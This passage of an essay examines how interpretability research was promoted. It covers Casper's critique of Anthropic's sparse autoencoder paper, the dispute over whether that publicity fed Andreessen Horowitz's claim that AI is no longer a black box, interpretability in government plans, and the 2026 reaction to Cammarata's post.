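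Three of the ten outcomes happened, and they were the only ones to which Casper had given more than a 50% chance. One was a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, which Casper thought Anthropic had achieved by identifying specific features relevant to safety. One of the seven that did not happen was to roughly match or beat other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour that the model had learned from its training data.

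Casper also scored the paper. For each prediction with probability *p*, the paper gained 1 − *p* if the prediction came true and lost *p* if it did not. The total was −0.74, so he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

The score of −0.74 sounds worse than it is, because Casper had expected between three and four of his ten predictions to come true, and three did. Under this rule, the total equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of all ten probabilities, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74.

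An example with invented probabilities shows how easily this can happen. Suppose he had given 90% to each of the three predictions that came true and 15% to each of the other seven. These add up to 3.75, so the paper would have scored −0.75 even though the predictions he thought likely were exactly the ones that came true. One more success would have raised the real score to +0.26. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. Casper's case depends much more on which predictions failed, because an engineer would most want to see the missing comparison with other methods.

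### The charge of safety washing

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" and thought sparse autoencoders could be useful in several ways. He objected that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples and easy demonstrations when it should have been testing its tools against the alternatives on practical tasks. He wrote that he was "beginning to be concerned" that safety washing might explain the company's approach better than practical safety work. He did not claim to have proved this suspicion about Anthropic's motives.

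Casper gave several reasons. Anthropic made sweeping claims, such as saying that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", which a casual reader could take to mean far more than the experiments had shown. It did not discuss earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to represent a clear concept until researchers look at different data. It also did not submit the work to peer review, where an outside expert might have raised both points. Yet the company and its staff promoted each paper with many posts, and the New York Times published an article about this one the day it appeared. Casper believed Anthropic had arranged the timing, though he thought the article dealt helpfully with the paper's limitations.

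Casper also blamed this promotion for a viral claim that researchers would solve interpretability and that AI models would therefore be safe. He said more cautiously that it "seems to have led" to Andreessen Horowitz's statement, which he described as a policy memo dismissing the concerns of AI safety advocates.

One reader of his post replied that it was unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo, because the company's researchers had been clear that the problem was far from solved. That same day, Chris Olah had told The New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", but that the scariest one no longer seemed to be a roadblock. Another reader thought that nobody had misled the investors and that they had simply lied to governments.

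Casper accepted that these points were "basically fair" but still thought it was worth asking where the misconception came from. He expected that Anthropic's broad claims had contributed. A third reader partly agreed, suggesting that researchers could reasonably write their statements to be harder to misuse, even if the extra work turned out not to be worth it.

Others defended the research, and one asked why the steering examples did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen edits that suited their method and had not compared the results with those of other methods. He would have preferred them to fix a list of edits first and then test whether autoencoders could make them. Wu and colleagues' comparison the following year came much closer to that design, and sparse autoencoders did badly in it, which supports Casper on this point.

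Another reader argued that it was important to find out whether the method worked on a large model, because it could have worked worse there and outside researchers could not run the experiment, whereas they could run many of the tests Casper wanted. This is a good defence of the paper, but not of the way Anthropic promoted it.

The most relevant reply to the promotion was that eye-catching results help build excitement about interpretability. If that is true, the field has to accept some risk of misunderstanding in return for attention, although a striking demonstration need not mislead people. Yudkowsky describes a late 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, using a version of Meta's Llama model that wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations on the word "bigger" were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses.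 When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. But he also thought that the same error would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, and that the result brought nobody closer to knowing how language models hold a conversation. He already knew the field well, and a politician who saw the same demonstration would have found it harder to judge how much remained unexplained.

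The dispute did not prevent later cooperation. In January 2025 Casper co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and with Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The title alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry had already solved the problem.

### Whether Anthropic's publicity caused the false claim

The order of events rules out part of Casper's argument. Andreessen Horowitz made all three statements before the May 2024 paper, so only the publicity of October 2023 could have influenced them. The defence of Anthropic has the same problem, because Andreessen Horowitz could not have read in November 2023 what Olah told a newspaper the following May. Both arguments depend on what someone could have learned in the four weeks between Anthropic's announcement on 5 October and the letter.

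In its October summary, Anthropic described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science." A careful reader of the summary would not have thought the problem was solved, but a hurried lobbyist could have taken this remark to mean that the hard part was over, especially in a sector where people often assume that engineering problems will be solved.

Two weeks before the letter, the Hard Fork episode on opening the black box also had a segment about a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders. That gave people at the firm a reason to listen to the episode, though nobody has said that they did.

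The claim may have had other sources. OpenAI had published its attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons that May, and companies had been selling "explainable AI" software for years. Whatever the source, the firm also had a motive to make the claim, since the black box problem was an obstacle to its argument. None of the people who backed the claim has publicly explained where it came from.

The link from Anthropic's publicity to the false claim is therefore an inference. The timing fits, and the phrase "recent advancements" suggests that the firm had some news in mind, but no testimony supports the link. Even if the idea came from Anthropic's announcement, the firm turned an early result on a tiny model into a finished solution. Carmack's admission suggests a simpler explanation for the endorsements, which is that he, at least, signed the letter without checking it.

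### Interpretability in government plans

Publicity could also have persuaded governments to fund or require interpretability research. Some researchers argue that the lack of interpretability hinders every current attempt to regulate AI. If they are right, officials would have a strong reason to support the work.

European officials were cautious about interpretability. When the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in March 2025, one reader complained on an AI safety forum that it did not mention interpretability, even in connection with transparency. Another replied that the code was meant to set outcomes rather than methods, and that the techniques were not yet good enough to mandate. Amodei took much the same view of mandatory tests in his essay a month later. This lack of official interest may show that people understood the field's limits.

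The clearest official support came from the United States. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House wrote that people poorly understand how the most advanced AI systems work inside and often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It saw this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It called for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and for the next national plan for AI research to prioritise the same subjects.

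The Trump administration's plan encourages companies to release open models and also admits that nobody fully understands them. The second point is the reverse of what Andreessen Horowitz had told Biden, even though the administration shared the firm's enthusiasm for open-source AI and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, was advising the White House on AI policy at the time.

The plan came three months after Amodei's essay, so the essay could have influenced it. But the plan's passage on interpretability mentions neither Anthropic nor any of the publicity episodes. The government was also interested in the subject before the essay appeared. When the White House asked the public for ideas for the plan in February 2025, it listed the explainability of AI outputs among the topics. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

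Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, joined the White House in April 2025 and became one of the plan's main drafters. He had already asked whether people would ever understand neural networks in a 2024 post that began with policymakers' complaints about black boxes. Ball followed AI research closely, so he probably knew about Anthropic's results, but he would not have needed the essay to make him think about the subject. On the available evidence, publicity may have helped keep interpretability in officials' minds, but it did not put the subject on the American government's agenda.

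### The coverage of 2026

Some later journalism put more emphasis on how much remained unknown. In a May 2024 headline, Wired reported that Anthropic had "Figured Out a Way to Look Inside" the black box. In February 2026, The New Yorker headlined its long article about the company's research "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either". Headlines are a crude measure, and two can't establish a trend.

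In October 2026, Cammarata published a 26,000-word post on how understandable neural networks are. He argued that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, not to unrelated concepts as researchers had thought.

Reactions to a Goodfire researcher's post were at least as enthusiastic as any in 2023 or 2024. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The timing helped because incidents with AI agents that summer had left the industry eager for better ways to oversee its models.

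Other researchers objected almost immediately. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

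Hilton's figure and others like it are judgements rather than measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and say that a similar figure on their page is "not a calculated figure". The public can learn from such numbers that a great deal remains unknown, but not whether Cammarata is right about individual neurons.

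Hilton's complaint resembles Casper's, since both men feared that outsiders would mistake an interesting result for a solution. But readers could find the other side sooner in 2026 than in 2023. The Press Herald's article on the 2023 letter did not mention the false claim, and Casado and Carmack took about seven months to make their public admissions. In 2026, the summary of MIT Technology Review's report presented the praise and the objections together within days of the post. It also included a correction from Cammarata, who said that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He acknowledged that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter, and said that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models.
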